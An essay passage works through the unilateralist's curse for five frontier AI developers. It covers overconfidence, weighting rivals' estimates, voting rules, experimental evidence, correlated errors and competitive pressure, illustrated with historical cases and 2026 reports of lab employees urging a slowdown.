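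A developer that thinks it is the best-informed has more reason to support a majority vote than it might expect. Suppose it thinks it is four times as precise as each of its four rivals. By its own estimates, it would wrongly take a step worth −1 about 2.3% of the time, but if each developer can act alone, the chance that at least one takes the step is 51%. Under a majority vote, the group would wrongly approve the step only about 1.7% of the time. The vote is therefore slightly safer than letting this developer decide for everyone, even if it is right about its relative precision.

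Requiring one other developer to agree would also help a great deal. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, discusses a weaker form of the curse in which any two actors can take a step together. With five developers, at least two would wrongly favour a step worth −1 about 18% of the time, while at least one would do so 58% of the time. Under the two-developer requirement, they would miss a step worth +1 only about 0.3% of the time.

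### Which mistake costs more

A developer that combines its estimate with four others can give itself too much weight or too little. To compare the two mistakes, suppose all five errors are independent and an ordinary developer's error has a variance of 1. The error variance of a weighted average is the sum of the individual error variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. If all five developers are equally precise and get equal weight, the variance is 5 × (1/5)² = 0.2.

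A developer that wrongly claims to be twice as precise as the rest gives itself a weight of 1/3 and each of its four rivals 1/6. The variance is then (1/3)² + 4 × (1/6)² ≈ 0.222, which is 11% higher than the 0.2 that equal weights would give. If the developer really is twice as precise but uses equal weights, the variance is 0.18, which is 8% higher than the 0.167 that the correct weights would give.

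| Size of the advantage | Variance added by wrongly claiming it | Variance added by wrongly ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as precise | 11% | 8% |
| Five times as precise | 79% | 51% |

Wrongly believing it is the best-informed therefore adds more error than failing to recognize that it is. With no other evidence, a developer is also more likely to make the first mistake, because it has only a 1 in 5 chance of being the best-informed. If one of the five is twice as precise as the rest and nobody knows which, equal weights give the combined estimate a variance of 0.18. If a developer doubles its own weight, the variance is 0.167 one time in five, but 0.208 the other four times, when it underweights the real expert. The average is 0.2, or 11% more than with equal weights. A developer would have to be more than about 68% sure of being the expert for doubling its weight to reduce the expected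 variance.

A developer can give itself a weight between an equal share and double that. Suppose it has the strong evidence described earlier, which raised its chance of being the best-informed developer to 57%. If the best-informed developer is twice as precise as the others, it should give itself about 25% of the total weight, slightly more than an equal share of 20%. If the best-informed developer is five times as precise, it should give itself about 30%. In either case, near-equal weights are a sensible starting point, and a developer should move away from them gradually as its evidence improves.

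The argument fails if the rivals' errors are not independent of one another. If those errors are moderately correlated (0.5), the four rivals together deserve only about 62% of the weight, and the developer deserves 38% even though it is no more precise than any of them. If all four simply repeat one flawed test, the developer deserves half. It also deserves more if rivals misreport their estimates for commercial advantage, or if it has found a specific error in their work. The developer can show rivals a specific error and see whether they can answer, which it can't do with a general feeling of superiority.

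Weighting the developers' estimates equally may also be wrong because it leaves out people who chose not to become developers. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take a step only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the ability. People who considered frontier AI too dangerous to build did not found companies to build it. If the five developers are the optimists who remained, pooling only their estimates will give too favourable a result, however modest each developer is, so the pool should include outsiders.

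### What people do when anyone can act

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, with 1,518 participants, that tested whether people are as cautious as the theory recommends. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges considered scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. The people who could take the step shared a goal but had different information about whether it would help.

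People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, so they usually acted too often. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from taking steps that looked worthwhile. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, this dislike led to fewer mistaken actions.

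One of the games involved two boxes, one of which held a prize. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation for a Santa Fe Institute course, describes the rules and approximates the results. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses box B, in which case the whole group must open B. Each player gets a private hint of known strength. A hint of strength 80, for example, has an 80% chance of being right. Players decide in advance how strong a hint they need before they will choose box B.

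In the simulation, with a one-cent prize and three players, the average threshold is 75.8, close to the best value of about 75. With 40 players it rises only to 76.7, although the best value is about 96. If the prize is in box A and all 40 players use the average threshold, the chance that somebody wrongly imposes B is about 90%, compared with about 5% at the best threshold. A one-dollar prize raises the average threshold by 4.4 points, which makes groups of three too cautious but helps groups of 40 only a little. Because Baldava used simple formulas to approximate the original data, the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

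The five frontier developers in the opening case know the stakes are high, which is closer to the situation in which fear of blame helped. However, responsibility inside a company is spread across many people, and a company can also be blamed for falling behind. The AI researchers answered questions about scenarios, without investors or colleagues waiting for a decision.

People may have acted because they overlooked what other people's restraint implied, so Lewis and colleagues' main finding also doesn't show that they acted because they thought they were better informed than everyone else. In *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), Cohen and Li analyse this kind of oversight with a simple game. Conditions are good three times out of four. Player 1 can see them and takes part only when they are good. Player 2 can't see them, and gains 1 by taking part if player 1 does too. If player 2 takes part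 alone, they lose 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones.

If player 2 is careful, she realises that she would be alone only when conditions are bad. On average, joining is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −1/2, so she stays out. If she knows exactly how often player 1 stays away but treats those absences as unrelated to the conditions, she expects to lose 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 2 on average when she is alone. Joining then seems to be worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = +1/4, so she joins.

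Developers could make the same mistake without conceit, but conceit would make it harder to correct. Pointing out what a rival's restraint implies may change the mind of a developer that had overlooked it, but is less likely to persuade one that had noticed the restraint and dismissed it.

### Whether developers would correct themselves

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* objects that the curse applies only to people who act naively on their own evidence. In its example, five agents each have evidence that is right 75% of the time. If they all naively follow it, at least one takes a bad step 76% of the time. Rational agents will sometimes hold back despite favourable evidence. The essay's method implies that each agent should act on favourable evidence about 43% of the time, which cuts the chance that a bad step goes ahead to 43%. The agents then miss a good step about 14% of the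 time.

Armstrong (2012) shows in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that if identical agents all follow the strategy that works best when everyone uses it, none can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. Shading can therefore last without enforcement, at least among agents who want the same outcome.

Counting good and bad steps together, the five rational agents are still wrong about 29% of the time, compared with 38% for naive ones. If one agent decided for everyone, the group would be wrong 25% of the time, which supports Armstrong's remark that giving agents different roles could plausibly do better. With a majority vote, the group would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

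The objection also depends on developers not overrating their own evidence. Armstrong's agents are identical, and the agents in the essay know that everyone's evidence is equally good. As in the earlier example, a developer that thinks its own evidence is 75% reliable and its rivals' only 55% will go ahead even after taking into account that all four have held back. If all five developers think this way, they act as naive agents would, and a bad step goes ahead 76% of the time.

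Evidence about whether real people correct themselves is mixed. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a study in which jurors' individual behaviour followed the theory fairly well, and another in which firms bid with impressive rationality in federal auctions. Cohen and Li report that the winner's curse persists in laboratories despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among extremely experienced bidders. In one experiment, construction managers who bid for contracts at work did no better than students, probably because they had learned rules of thumb on the job and didn't apply them in the laboratory.

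Cohen and Li note that many of the decisions where the mistake matters happen only once, such as buying a particular company. A developer may get plenty of practice at releasing models, but it will get little or none at steps that could cause a catastrophe.

Society may also correct developers that don't correct themselves. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often keep the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI falls into all three categories. There is little data on rare disasters, so people have to rely on theoretical models, and their estimates can differ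 widely. For the developers in the opening case, this means larger errors and fewer people who could catch them.

### Shared errors

The five developers learn from much the same sources, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the curse. If each pair of developers' errors has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one developer takes a step worth −1 falls from 58% to about 41%. If they all make the same error, the chance falls to 16%, the same as for a single developer.

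But shared errors weaken the remedy even more. If the developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, acting on the average of five estimates leads to a mistake about 10% of the time, instead of 1.3%. The developers therefore gain less from listening to one another, and an outsider who works differently can be more useful than a fifth developer, even if the outsider's estimate is fairly imprecise and the developer's is good.

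If errors are independent, a developer that overrates its precision ignores useful information from its rivals. If errors are mostly shared, it loses less by ignoring rivals, but it may be just as wrong to ignore outside critics. It might correctly see that its rivals have nothing to add and still be far too confident in a view that all the developers hold.

### Overconfident pessimists

An overconfident developer can also be too pessimistic. If a joint safety measure worth +1 needs all five developers to sign, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. Like the optimist, a developer with an estimate of −1.5 will overrule four rivals averaging +1 if it thinks it is more than 8/3 times as precise as each of them.

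Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect national interests, but others may reflect an honest minority view of what would be best for everyone. Shading applies to vetoes too, and with the priors and errors in their numerical example, each of five members should refuse only if its estimate is below about −1.13.

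Overrating its precision makes a developer less willing to change its mind in response to other people, whether it favours action or caution. The rules then determine whether the most optimistic or the most pessimistic developer prevails. Today a developer can usually build or release a system without its rivals' consent, so overconfident optimists are the greater danger. If a future agreement required unanimous approval for every release, overconfident pessimists could block systems that would have prevented harm, whereas a majority vote would restrain both groups.

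### The record of people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone for the common good would do so less often, by enough to cancel the curse. They concede that this principle might have done harm in the past, since mavericks and dissidents started much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, develops this objection with examples such as Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to their friends and the threat of prison, and that another general rule in favour of deference would only slow progress further. It recommends that people who want to stop something explain the specific harm it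 would do instead of appealing to such a rule.

The record of mavericks may look better than it was because, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, the successful ones may be more memorable. They describe Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Austin's multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

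Bostrom and colleagues also argue that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm. If people in the past deferred too much to authority, the curse may have happened to bring them closer to the right balance. On this view, conformity helps only where the pressure to go along with others is already weak. That pressure seems weak among frontier developers, whose founders and investors expect them to move first.

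Several of the famous cases also differ from the opening one because the people involved had different goals. The curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Schindler didn't share the Nazi authorities' goals, so their opposition wasn't evidence that he was mistaken. A comment on the essay makes the same point about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers. Likewise, a developer that thinks its rivals care only about profit can discount their eagerness, but it has no such reason to discount their restraint, because restraint costs them money.

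People can also conform only in their actions and remain free to disagree. Another commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". If developers copied one another's opinions, their errors would become more alike and a vote among them would be less informative. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks together. Nobody had to change their mind before joining the pause. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

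### Whether rivalry matters more

Perhaps developers take dangerous steps mainly because they fear losing, and would take them even if they judged their own precision perfectly. Much of what people at these companies said in 2026 supports this view. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

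Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He included his own company in that judgment, which suggests he does not think OpenAI alone can be trusted to judge the danger. Incentives, market structure and public policy may determine whether developers put speed or safety first, according to a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn described by UChicago Harris (2026).

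Competition probably explains more of the general pace of AI development than developers overrating their precision does. A company can think that everyone, including itself, is moving too fast and still keep up with the others. Employees and executives do have reason to blame competition, though, since it is less embarrassing than poor judgment.

Developers would still disagree without the rivalry, however, as the opening case shows. A binding agreement never to take a harmful step would also need a common way of judging which steps are harmful, such as a vote or an outside body, and a developer that overrates its precision is likely to resist that requirement.

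Overconfidence and rivalry can also reinforce each other. A developer that expects a rival to take a dangerous step anyway may take it first because it thinks it would handle the consequences better. But *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* argues that less reliable actors take harmful steps more often and are also likely to make more mistakes in carrying them out. The developer that goes first may therefore be among the least able to do so safely.

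A developer may also misjudge the race. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion. He told nobody until war broke out, when he confided in colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. This helped start the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.
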